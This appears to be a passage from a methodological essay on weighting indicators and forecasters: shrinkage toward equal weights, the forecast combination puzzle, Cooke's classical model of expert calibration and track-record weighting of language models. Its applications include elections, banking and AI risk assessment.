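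A later paper by the same pair, *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019), compares results by training-set size on 13 real datasets. Equal weights predicted best on very small training sets and fell behind on large ones. For 442 diabetes patients, equal weights led up to about 25 training cases and trailed beyond 40. But for the rents of 2,053 apartments, they beat the standard methods at every size, up to about 1,500 training cases and ten indicators. If the best weights explained a quarter of the variation in rents, equal weights must have lost less than about 2% of that explained variation to stay ahead with so many training cases.

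Lichtenberg and Şimşek also set the direction of each indicator's effect differently in the two datasets. For the apartments they guessed, expecting newer buildings and warm water to raise the rent. They could not guess for the blood measurements, so they used a regression on all the patients to choose the indicators and their signs, as a stand-in for a doctor's knowledge. Those patients included the test cases, so the equal-we
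ights model used some information from the cases it was tested on.

### Shrinkage

An analyst does not have to choose between the two extremes. Shrinkage starts from the fitted weights and pulls them part of the way toward a simple default. Richard Darlington worked out the simplest case in 1978, as de Rooij and colleagues recount. With one indicator that has a true correlation r with the outcome, and n cases, the expected error is lowest when the analyst multiplies the fitted weight by

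s = 1 / (1 + (1 − r²) / (r² × (n − 3)))

For a correlation of 0.3, s is 0.82 with 50 cases and 0.95 with 200. Because s is always below 1, the unshrunk weight is never the best.

Darlington's formula shrinks toward zero, as do standard methods such as ridge regression and the lasso. That is an odd default for indicators that experts chose because they expected them to matter. Lichtenberg and Şimşek shrink the weights toward one another instead. Their method picks the weights that minimise

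(sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (sum of squared differences between every pair of weights)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. At zero, the result is ordinary regression. As λ grows, differences between weights become more costly, until all the weights are equal. If the k indicators are standardised and uncorrelated, the solution for n cases is simply

new weight = average fitted weight + w × (fitted weight − average fitted weight), where w = n / (n + λk)

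Suppose regression gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With w at one half, they become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

The best value of w depends on how much the true weights vary and how noisy the fitted ones are. The next table shows the approximate loss compared with using the true weights, in percentage points of the outcome's variance. It assumes five uncorrelated indicators that together explain 30% of that variance, with true weights that have a standard deviation of 0.1.

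| Cases | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Best mixture | Best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| 70 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

Equal and fitted weights perform equally well at 70 cases, or 14 per indicator, which is close to Dawes's rule of thumb. The mixture has half the loss of either at that point. Its advantage is greatest where it is hardest to choose between equal and fitted weights, and almost disappears when there are plenty of data.

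The pattern is much the same on real data. Averaged over the 13 datasets, the Lichtenberg and Şimşek method did best on small to medium training sets and tied with the other penalised methods on large ones. It clearly beat the other two on five datasets and roughly matched them on the remaining eight. But these results assumed that the analyst knew the sign of each weight. When the method had to estimate the signs from the training data, its average advantage disappeared, though it still did no worse than the elastic net, a standard method that shrinks weights toward zero. Most of the benefit seems to have come from expert knowledge of the signs, as Dawes would have expected.

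De Rooij and colleagues tried a similar idea, predicting symptoms of depression from a questionnaire about nine ways of coping with distress. Shrinking toward equal weights gave a cross-validated squared error of 88.45, against 92.16 for shrinking toward zero. This 4% improvement comes from one dataset, so it is weak evidence by itself. Under a stricter penalty, seven of the nine scales kept the same weight of about 0.14, while catastrophising got 0.64 and positive reappraisal got −0.16. A plain sum would have counted positive reappraisal in the wrong direction, but the data were strong enough to correct its sign despite the penalty.

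*Robust Priors for Regularized Regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2021) tested two defaults on 20 datasets that psychologists have long used to study simple decision rules. The task was to choose which of two options scored higher on an outcome. One default was tallying, which gives indicators equal weight by counting how many favour each option. The other was take-the-best, which uses only the most valid indicator on which the options differ. In earlier comparisons on these datasets, take-the-best had chosen correctly 71% of the time, equal weights 69% and regression 68%.

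The method first fits the simple rule to the training data and then minimises

(sum of squared prediction errors) + θ × (sum of squared differences between each weight and the simple rule's weight)

for the continuous case, with a logistic version for choices. Each training set had 50 pairs of options, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 random splits at every penalty strength. Both defaults gave good predictions however large θ was. Ridge regression did well overall but deteriorated under strong penalties, as its weights approached zero and its choices approached guessing. The content of the default mattered too. When the team shuffled the regression weights among the indicators and used those as the default, the method was no longer robust.

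### What tuning needs

Because shrinkage can reproduce equal weights, fitted weights and anything between them, an analyst with a decent record of outcomes mostly doesn't need to settle the old argument over which is better. Cross-validation can choose the penalty, and the result will rarely be much worse than the better of equal and fitted weights. Morris, in *Microcomputer Selection of a Predictor Weighting Algorithm*, compared ordinary regression, ridge regression, a method based on principal components and equal weights on several datasets. Each was the most accurate under some conditions, but Morris could not tell in advance which would be, so the sensible course was to test them on the data at hand.

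But tuning the penalty takes data, and a handful of cases is too few to show how strong it should be. That is why equal weights beat the tuned method of Lichtenberg and Şimşek on the smallest training sets, even though the tuned method could have copied them exactly. Minimally Sufficient concludes from this that an analyst with very few outcomes should use them all to test a rule chosen beforehand, and start fitting weights only when there are more. If there is just enough data to fit weights but not to tune the penalty, the results on the 20 datasets suggest erring toward a strong penalty, provided the default is sensible.

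Shrinking weights toward equality can be the wrong default. In simulations where 90% of the 200 indicators were irrelevant, the lasso, which can set weights to exactly zero, beat it over much of the range of training sizes.

Tuning a rule by ordinary cross-validation also doesn't test whether it works in another population or a later period. Charles Mosier described this problem in 1951, as de Rooij and colleagues note. Someone assessing the risk of a catastrophe that has never occurred can still choose a penalty, but the choice is then a judgment about how close to equal the true weights are.

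### Elections, banks, patients and images

Green and Armstrong (2015) make the most general case for simplicity. They found 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods in 32 papers. None of the papers favoured complexity on balance, and in the 25 that gave figures, complexity raised forecast errors by 27% on average. They advise clients who want accuracy to accept forecasts only from simple, evidence-based procedures. But they count a method as simple if decision-makers can easily understand it, which would include a small regression as well as equal weights. Averaging across so many fields also hides the conditions under which fitted weights beat equal weights.

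**Elections.** In the same issue, Andreas Graefe took nine published regression models of US presidential vote shares and replaced their weights with equal ones. Over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, equal weights reduced the error of six of the nine models, and error was 5% lower on average. A single equal-weighted model with all 27 variables from the nine models had an average error of 1.3 percentage points, 48% lower than the typical regression model's.

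Sample size explains most of this. A forecaster who used every election from 1948 to 2008 would have had only 16 to learn from. That is too few to estimate 27 weights by ordinary regression, but equal weights can use all 27 variables without adding estimation error. The extra variables improved the forecasts far more than changing the weights did. Vote shares are also fairly predictable, which would favour fitted weights if there were more elections.

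**Bank failure.** A bank's leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total assets. This is an equal-weights rule, even though it looks like a single indicator, because every dollar of assets counts the same. The risk-weighted ratio counts risky assets more heavily. Under the original international rules, a loan to an ordinary company counted in full, a home mortgage at half, and most rich countries' government bonds at zero.

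In 2014, David Aikman and colleagues at the Bank of England and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied 116 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio did better than the risk-weighted ratio at separating the banks that later failed from those that survived. The sample is larger than the one for elections, but all the failures came from one crisis, so it contains less independent information than 116 unrelated cases would.

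Instability is the likelier explanation here. Regulators and banks had based risk weights on calmer years. The weights also changed how banks behaved, because a bank could hold more assets for the same capital by choosing those with low weights. Some of those assets, including highly rated mortgage securities, then caused much of the damage. More data from the calm years would not have solved this. Equal weights can also change how banks behave, because a bank that faces only a leverage limit can raise its returns by holding riskier assets. The leverage ratio might therefore have predicted less well if regulators everywhere had relied on it.

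**Investment.** Investors face a related problem when they divide money between assets. The theoretically best shares depend on each asset's expected return and on how the assets move together. For 50 assets, that means estimating 50 average returns and 1,275 variances and covariances. According to *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026), Victor DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that an investor would need about five centuries of data before the calculated shares reliably beat equal ones. Returns are so hard to predict that even thousands of monthly observations are not enough, and markets would change long before an investor had collected them.

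**Clinical risk.** In medicine, researchers mainly compare fitted weights with more complex machine learning methods, which can also capture curved relationships and interactions between indicators. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 such studies in 2019. The median study had 1,250 patients, 19 candidate indicators and 8 cases of the predicted event per indicator. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning did no better on average than logistic regression at ranking patients by risk. It appeared better in the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, but that may be due to how researchers ran those tests.

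Limited samples are part of the reason. In *PMLBmini*, Knauer, Grimm and Rodner (2024) also found that automated machine learning and deep learning often failed to do appreciably better than logistic regression across 44 datasets from various subjects, each with at most 500 cases. But more cases do not always help. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) predicts the wages of 5,150 never-married American workers. A penalised linear model explained 28% of the variance in new cases, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, explained 27%, and a neural network that was not fully tuned explained 15%. The recorded indicators leave out much of what determines a wage or a patient's recovery. If the effects of those indicators are roughly additive, a flexible model can improve little on a linear one.

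**Images.** Complex models are clearly better at recognising objects in photographs. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, entrants trained their models on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network with 60 million parameters. The right label was missing from its five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry, which used hand-designed features.

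Image recognition has the opposite conditions to an election forecast. Data are plentiful, the test photographs came from the same sources as the training ones, and people can name most of the objects, so the pictures clearly contain enough information to identify them. Equal weights would not work here because they require knowing whether each input counts for or against a conclusion, and a single pixel has no such known direction. A brighter pixel in the top left corner, for example, does not make a photograph more likely to show a dog.

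| Domain | Sample | Stability | Predictability | Better method | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US elections | Under 20 elections | Moderate | Fairly high | Equal weights | Too few cases |
| Large banks | 116 banks, one crisis | Low | Moderate | Equal weights on assets | Weights from calm years, which banks exploited |
| Investment | Decades of monthly returns | Low | Very low | Equal shares | Noise, and many quantities to estimate |
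| Clinical risk | Median of 1,250 patients | Fairly high | Moderate | Logistic regression ties with machine learning | Few events, roughly additive effects |
| Images | 1.2 million photographs | High | Very high | Neural network | Plentiful data, no meaningful directions |

Forecasts of harm from AI are closest to the rows for elections and banks, because there are few outcomes and the systems change quickly. Fitted weights are better suited to measurements of AI capability, because benchmark scores are numerous and predict one another well.

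### Indices of AI capability

The simplest index of capability is a system's average score across benchmarks. The fitted index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, instead estimates a capability for each system, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The expected score of system m on benchmark b is

score = S(slope of b × (capability of m − difficulty of b))

where S converts log-odds to a probability. A system whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The aim is to put systems on one scale even if they took different tests, since benchmarks soon become too easy to separate the newest systems.

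When every system has taken every test and all the slopes are equal, a maximum-likelihood fit of this formula gives the same ranking as the plain average. The rankings can differ when some systems have missed tests or the slopes are unequal.

Missing scores cause the larger errors. Suppose three benchmarks have difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, all with a slope of 1. System A has a capability of 1 and should score 95%, 73% and 27%, an average of 65%. System B has a capability of 0 and should score 88% and 50% on the first two, but its developer never ran the hardest test. B's published scores average 69%, so B ranks above A even though it scores lower on both tests they share. A fitted index ranks A first. An assessor could also correct the ranking by averaging only the shared tests, but that discards the other scores.

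Unequal slopes can change the ranking even when no scores are missing. The maximum-likelihood ranking then follows an average weighted by each benchmark's slope. If system P scores 60% on three benchmarks and system Q scores 45%, 70% and 70%, Q has the higher plain average, 61.7% to 60%. If the first benchmark's slope is twice that of the others, P has the higher weighted average, 60% to 57.5%. Such reversals mostly affect systems with uneven scores, such as one unusually good at coding, and systems that were already nearly tied.

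For most systems, the choice between fitted and equal weights hardly matters. Zhu's data had no missing scores, and most of the variance lay along a single component. The plain average of the benchmarks would correlate at least 0.98 with that component even if the benchmarks' loadings on it had a standard deviation as large as a third of their mean.

Zhu's prediction test also fits the break-even formula fairly well. The three statistical factors explained about 81% of the variation in held-out scores, about four percentage points more than the plain mean did. At those figures, the break-even point is about five cases per indicator, and Zhu had nearly nine. That would be far too few for most social science outcomes, but benchmark scores are unusually predictable. The calculation favors the fitted method because it counts several configurations as independent cases when they were really the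 same model at different reasoning settings.

A fitted index sets each benchmark's slope by how closely the benchmark follows general capability rather than danger, which is a drawback for risk assessment that better estimation will not remove. A test of a specialised skill, such as troubleshooting a virus culture, may correlate weakly with the other benchmarks and so get a shallow slope and a small weight. If that skill is what a would-be attacker lacks, the index gives little weight to the most relevant test. A plain average has the same problem when most of the benchmarks measure something else, so an assessor concerned with one kind of harm would do better to look at the relevant tests separately.

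## Equal weights or track-record weights for forecasters and models

An assessor who pools forecasts can give more weight to the forecasters or models that did best on past questions. Because every source estimates the same quantity, the assessor doesn't have to guess a direction or find a common scale, as they would when weighting indicators. The weights are still subject to estimation error, though, and most records of past accuracy are short.

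### The best weights for two forecasts

In 1969, John Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best way to average two forecasts. Suppose neither forecaster is too high or too low on average, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. If the first forecaster gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

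and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

For example, suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 1.2 and the correlation is 0.5. Then w, the weight on the better forecaster, is (1.44 − 0.6) / (1 + 1.44 − 1.2), or 0.68, and the combined error has a variance of 0.87. A plain average has a variance of 0.91, and the better forecaster alone has a variance of 1. Averaging the forecasts reduces the variance by 0.09, and choosing the best weights reduces it by another 0.04.

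The best weights depend heavily on the correlation between the two forecasters' errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, each forecaster's weight is inversely proportional to their error variance, and the better one gets 0.59. If the correlation is 0.83, the ratio of the two standard deviations, the worse forecaster gets no weight. Above that, the worse forecaster's weight is negative. At 0.9, for example, the better forecaster gets 1.29 and the worse one gets −0.29. A negative weight can make sense if the worse forecaster makes the same mistakes as the better one but larger, because the gap between their forecasts then shows which way both are wrong. However, an analyst would need to know the correlation very accurately to rely on a negative weight.

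High correlation between indicators made their weights matter less, but high correlation between forecasters can make their weights matter more. When the correlation is 0.9, the plain average has an error variance of 1.15, which is worse than using the better forecaster alone. If the two forecasters were equally accurate, equal weights would be best at any correlation.

The same approach works for more than two forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of 50 years of research, gives the general formula. It multiplies the inverse of the matrix of error variances and covariances by a column of ones, then rescales the resulting weights to add up to 1. For ten forecasters, the matrix has 55 separate entries.

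These results concern squared errors in forecasts of a quantity, but much of the reasoning also applies to probabilities. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) extends several of these results to a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score. One of them is that a weighted average scores better than its members do on average, by an amount that depends only on how much they disagree. If two forecasters say 10% and 30% and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, while the pooled forecast of 20% scores 0.04. If the event does happen, the pooled forecast is again better by 0.01.

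### What it costs to estimate the weights

In practice, nobody knows σ₁, σ₂ or ρ, so an analyst has to estimate the weights from past errors. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, compare the gain from the best weights with the cost of estimating them. With m forecasters and T past outcomes, estimated weights are expected to beat a plain average by

(variance with equal weights − variance with best weights) − (variance with best weights) × (m − 1) / T

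even when conditions are ideal for estimation. In the example, the first term is 0.039 and the second is 0.871 / T. The two are equal at about 22 past outcomes. With 10 outcomes, the estimated weights give an expected variance of about 0.96, clearly worse than the plain average's 0.91. With 50 they give 0.89, and no amount of data can bring the figure below 0.87.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show where the cost comes from. If the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, it adds the following to the variance of the combined error:

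variance of the estimated weight × variance of the difference between the forecasts

The difference between the forecasts in the example has a variance of 1.24, so the gain disappears once the estimated weight has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The standard deviation is still roughly that large after 22 outcomes, so an analyst could easily estimate any weight from 0.5 to 0.86 when the right one is 0.68.

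### The forecast combination puzzle

Researchers repeatedly found that plain averages did at least as well as carefully estimated weights, a pattern James Stock and Mark Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Wang and colleagues give a more recent example from M4, a large forecasting competition, where an equal-weighted combination came third on yearly data. Elliott and Liao studied 6,648 groups of three professional forecasters of US economic growth. Each group had more than 40 shared forecasts, and plain averages beat estimated weights on new data in about half the groups.

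Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating weights from limited data. If equal weights are best, or nearly so, an estimated weight can only move the forecast away from the best one. They found that the loss from estimating weights was usually small, and in one well-known economic example too small to matter. They advise anyone who does estimate weights to ignore the correlations between errors and use only each forecaster's own accuracy. In the example above, this gives a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.68 and a variance of 0.88. It keeps about three quarters of the possible gain without requiring an estimate of ρ.

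Claeskens and colleagues agree about the cause but think the mistake comes earlier, in the usual formula, which treats the weights as fixed numbers even though analysts use estimates. Once the weights are treated as random, the formula may no longer give the best ones. The combined forecast can then be biased even if each forecast is unbiased, and it can be less accurate than one of the original forecasts. In their simulations, which used 30 past observations, the standard estimated weights raised the error variance by 3 to 4% when the two forecasts were about equally good. When one forecast was much better, they lowered it by up to 16%, and simpler weights that ignore correlation lowered it by up to 14%.

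Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, offer a different explanation. Analysts usually fit each model first and then choose weights while holding the fitted models fixed. Frazier and colleagues show that after this two-step process, standard tests rarely detect a difference between two sets of weights, even if one is better. In one simulation the best weight was 0.25, yet tests detected its advantage over equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. They recommend fitting the models and the weights together, which they find removes the puzzle.

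According to Smith and Wallis, and to Claeskens and colleagues, estimated weights often do no better than equal weights because errors in estimating them cancel the gain. According to Frazier and colleagues, estimated weights may do better without the tests showing it, and a better method of fitting would increase the gain. An AI risk assessor can seldom use such a method, because they can't refit a human forecaster or another company's language model. But the result about weak tests still applies, so a study that finds no significant difference between equal and track-record weights may have had too few questions to detect one.

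Elliott and Liao add that even the best weights often improve little on equal weights. Professional forecasters of economic growth tend to be about equally accurate and to make similar errors. Elliott and Liao drew random sets of seven such forecasts. In nearly all sets, the possible gain was smaller than the accuracy lost by estimating the weights from 100 past outcomes. With 200 past outcomes, it was still smaller in about 90% of sets.

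The plain average does badly when some sources nearly duplicate others. In one of their simulations, two forecasters made independent errors and another six made very similar ones, so the plain average gave the six far too much influence. The error variance was 1.73 for the plain average, 1.61 for weights estimated from 100 outcomes, 1.53 for a plain average of only the best group of forecasters found by a search, and 1.50 for the best possible weights. But when only one of the eight should have been dropped, the plain average did better than the search, with a variance of 1.16 against 1.21. Several language models trained on much the same data could resemble the six similar forecasters, so an assessor might reasonably average them together first and then average the result with other sources.

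Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, warn against recommending the plain average for everything. Published comparisons often use forecasts that somebody has already screened, and researchers may be less inclined to report cases where the average did badly. Adding a poor or redundant forecast can make the average much worse, and an assessor who pools whatever forecasts exist has not screened out such forecasts.

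A combined forecast can aim to beat every individual forecast, which requires finding good weights for all of them, or it can have the more modest goal of matching the best one without knowing in advance which it is. With K forecasts and T past outcomes, the unavoidable added error scales roughly as K × ln(1 + T/K) / T for the first goal and ln(K) / T for the second. For 10 forecasts and 200 outcomes, these expressions equal 0.15 and 0.012. They leave out constants, so they aren't actual errors, but they suggest that identifying a clearly superior source takes far less data than fine-tuning the weights on ten good ones.

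### Weather forecasts

Track-record weights work well in weather forecasting. In 2005, Adrian Raftery and colleagues used Bayesian model averaging to combine five forecasts of temperature in the Pacific Northwest two days ahead. All five came from one weather model, started from different estimates of current conditions. The method corrects each forecast for its usual bias and puts a bell curve around it. The combined forecast is the weighted sum of the five curves:

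probability density of y = w₁g₁(y) + w₂g₂(y) + … + w₅g₅(y)

Raftery and colleagues chose the weights and the width of the curves that made the temperatures of the previous 25 days most probable, and updated both every day. A forecast that had recently been more useful got a larger weight.

The resulting single-number forecast had a typical error 7% lower than that of the best of the five and 8% lower than that of their plain average. Some of the improvement probably came from correcting biases, which an analyst could also do with equal weights.

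The conditions were close to ideal for estimating weights. Many weather stations report every day, so 25 days give many outcomes, although readings from neighbouring stations partly overlap. The atmosphere also follows the same physical laws from month to month, and forecasters find out within days if the weights perform poorly. Someone forecasting the first AI-assisted pandemic has none of these advantages.

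### How Cooke's classical model works

Roger Cooke developed the classical model at Delft University of Technology for problems where there are experts but hardly any data. Analysts have used it for volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and foodborne disease. The analyst creates a track record for the experts by asking them questions to which only the analyst knows the answers.

These are called seed questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao et al., 2022), a study of the flow of steel through the US economy, suggests asking what fraction of US pig iron was consumed in Indiana in a certain period. A seed question can also be about a future event, if the answer will arrive in time.

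For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers: a value the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

The calibration score measures how well the bins match those percentages. Let N be the number of seed questions, s the share of answers that fell in a bin and p the share that should have. The analyst adds up s × ln(s / p) over the four bins and multiplies the sum by 2N (Calleo, 2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*). The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 suggests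 that the expert's ranges are wrong.

The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score for the question is the sum of p × ln(p / r) over the bins, where r is the share of this interval that a bin covers. The analyst averages these scores over all the questions. On a question whose extended interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

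An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information. In the table below, three invented experts have each answered ten seed questions.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 64% |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 36% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.5 | 0.0045 | 0.3% |

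Expert C gave the narrowest ranges but gets almost no weight, because six of the ten answers fell outside them. Calibration nearly always affects the weights more than information does, since calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands and information scores seldom differ by more than a few times. A single answer can also change the weights a lot. The results for Experts A and B differ on only one answer, which fell inside one expert's range and below the other's, yet A's calibration score is more than twice B's.

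Finally, the analyst can exclude everyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. In the optimised version, the analyst tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product. If that cut-off were 0.5 in the example, A would get all the weight.

Critics have pointed out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert can sometimes score higher by reporting something other than an honest belief. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers, five on each side of the median, scores 0.55, while Expert A, whose ranges missed two, scores 0.83. An expert who noticed this could deliberately give a bad range on one or two questions to raise their score.

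### Tests on seed questions and on new ones

In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens found that Cooke's method did better than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. However, they scored both on the same seed questions that had determined Cooke's weights, which favours his method. Choosing the cut-off to maximise the score adds to this advantage.

Robert Clemen made this objection in the same year and retested 14 of the studies by leaving out one seed question at a time. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in nine. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur about one time in five. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) report in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that Clemen found Cooke's weights gave narrower but less well calibrated distributions than equal weights, and that Lin and Cheng found in 2009 that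 the two performed similarly.

Cooke replied that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is unfair to them. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's score, so the expert has more influence on the question used for the test. With only about ten questions, this effect can be substantial.

The most thorough later test is by Abigail Colson and Cooke, who in 2017 examined 33 studies done since 2006. On the original seed questions, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of the studies. They then calculated weights from 80% of the questions and scored the pools on the other 20%, for every possible split. Cooke's weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if there were no difference between the methods.

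However, that count uses the product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, Cooke's weights did worse on the held-out questions, scoring about 75% as high as equal weights. They won on the combined score because their information score, which rewards narrower ranges, was about twice as high. Whether this makes them better depends on the decision. A company choosing between two designs may want the narrower range, but a safety assessor may worry more about outcomes outside it.

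While planning a clinical trial for motor neurone disease, Williams and colleagues compared equal weights and Cooke's weights with a structured discussion in which the experts agreed on one distribution. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and the discussion did best, but the comparison involved only one group of experts.

### How much ten seed questions can show

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated. According to Williams and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Calleo found that 45 published studies used between 7 and 21 seed questions each, with a median of 10.

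The objection is right about small differences, but the experts in these studies are often badly calibrated. About 75% of the 453 experts in Calleo's collection had calibration scores below 0.05. In simulations with 30 independent seed questions, 96% of experts whose ranges were half as wide as they should have been scored below 0.05. The share fell to 65% for experts whose ranges were 65% of the right width, and to 23% for those at 80%. Thirty questions are therefore enough to identify badly overconfident experts but not to rank reasonably good ones.

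Seed questions on related subjects provide less evidence than their number suggests. The calibration test assumes that answers are independent, but one surprise can push many of them the same way. In Calleo's worst case, with 100 strongly dependent questions, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. The 100 questions were worth about 13 independent ones. In three real studies of political violence, terrorism and oil, 18 to 21 questions were worth 11 to 13 independent ones by Calleo's main estimates.

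Adding more questions of the same kind may not solve this. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number is worth no more than about 15 independent questions. Questions about AI could easily be this correlated, since many depend on how fast the field is moving. If progress was rapid, a forecaster who expected rapid progress everywhere would be right about 30 benchmarks, but that record would be closer to one independent success than to 30.

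Calleo also tested the weights on new questions, using two simulated panels, each with eight experts and 20 seed questions. Four experts were miscalibrated in one panel, and two were mildly miscalibrated in the other. Some of the calibrated experts knew more than others. The table shows the error on new questions divided by the error with equal weights, so a figure below 1 is better. The effective number of experts is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, which would be 8 if all the weights were equal.

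| Panel | Seed questions | Experts, optimised | Error, optimised | Experts, no cut-off | Error, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half miscalibrated | Independent | 1.4 | 0.95 | 3.1 | 0.83 |
| Half miscalibrated | Strongly dependent | 1.3 | 0.96 | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| Mostly calibrated | Independent | 1.3 | 1.01 | 4.4 | 0.84 |
| Mostly calibrated | Strongly dependent | 1.2 | 0.95 | 3.8 | 0.81 |

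Without a cut-off, Cooke's weights reduced the error by 16 to 19%. With an optimised cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and most of the gain disappeared. The optimised version loses the benefit of averaging several good experts, and it has only 20 questions to identify the best one. Correcting the scores for dependence made the predictions slightly worse. The uncorrected scores penalise every expert too much, but they penalise those who deserve little weight the most.

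These results probably overstate the benefit of track-record weights, because Calleo built large differences in skill between the experts into both panels. The problem with optimised cut-offs also occurs in real studies, however. In the study of political violence, all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001, and the optimised method gave 98% of the weight to one of them. That expert did best on the seed questions but still failed the test badly.

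### Language models as experts

Language models can answer thousands of seed questions at little cost, so the shortage of data is less severe. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) asked models for probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions. They set the weights using 20% of the questions in each subject and tested them on the rest. A model's weight in a subject rises exponentially with its average logarithmic score on the seed questions. Zheng and Zhang call this Cooke-style weighting, although it does not multiply calibration by information as Cooke's method does. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so the objection about honest answers doesn't apply.

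The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten choices per question.

| Method | Three strong models | Seven mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| Equal weights | 86.0 | 83.8 |
| One weight per model | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| A weight for each subject | 88.0 | 87.8 |

Track-record weights beat equal weights by 2 percentage points for the strong models and 4 for the mixed group. On MMLU, an easier benchmark, they made almost no difference among the strong models. The combination did about as well as the best single model on MMLU-Pro, so the weights mostly achieved what Qian and colleagues call the modest goal. This is still useful when nobody knows beforehand which model is best.

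Unequal weights help most when some sources are bad. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts to three real models and made all five confidently wrong about economics. Accuracy on the economics questions was then 67% with equal weights and 89% with subject-specific weights.

They also varied the amount of seed data for the seven mixed models. With five seed questions per subject, a single weight per model gave 86.5% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for separate weights for each subject. The single weight did better because it could draw on the seed questions from every subject. With 50 per subject, separate weights did better, at 87.4% compared with 86.8%. Both approaches beat equal weights even with the smallest set.

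The seed and test questions came from the same benchmark, which is the most favourable case for track-record weights. Zheng and Zhang note that the weights may not carry over if the seed questions differ from the questions being assessed. A model's record on exam questions is weak evidence of its forecasting skill, so an assessor would need questions about real events to measure that skill.

### How much seed data justifies unequal weights

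Under Elliott and Liao's formula, estimated weights start to beat a plain average roughly when the number of past outcomes exceeds (m − 1) / G. Here m is the number of forecasts being combined, and G is the reduction in error variance from using the best weights instead of equal ones, divided by the error variance with the best weights.

| Sources | Gain of 5% | Gain of 15% | Gain of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
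| 2 | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 80 | 27 | 8 |
| 10 | 180 | 60 | 18 |

Groups of professional forecasters with similar skill mostly belong in the first column. The last column describes groups in which some sources are far worse than others or nearly duplicate them. The smallest figures are too optimistic because the approximation becomes unreliable when there are few outcomes for each weight.

These figures are for independent questions. If the questions are as closely related as those in Calleo's three studies, an assessor would need roughly one and a half to two times as many. For five AI forecasters of similar skill, that means at least 120 resolved questions before fitted weights are likely to help.

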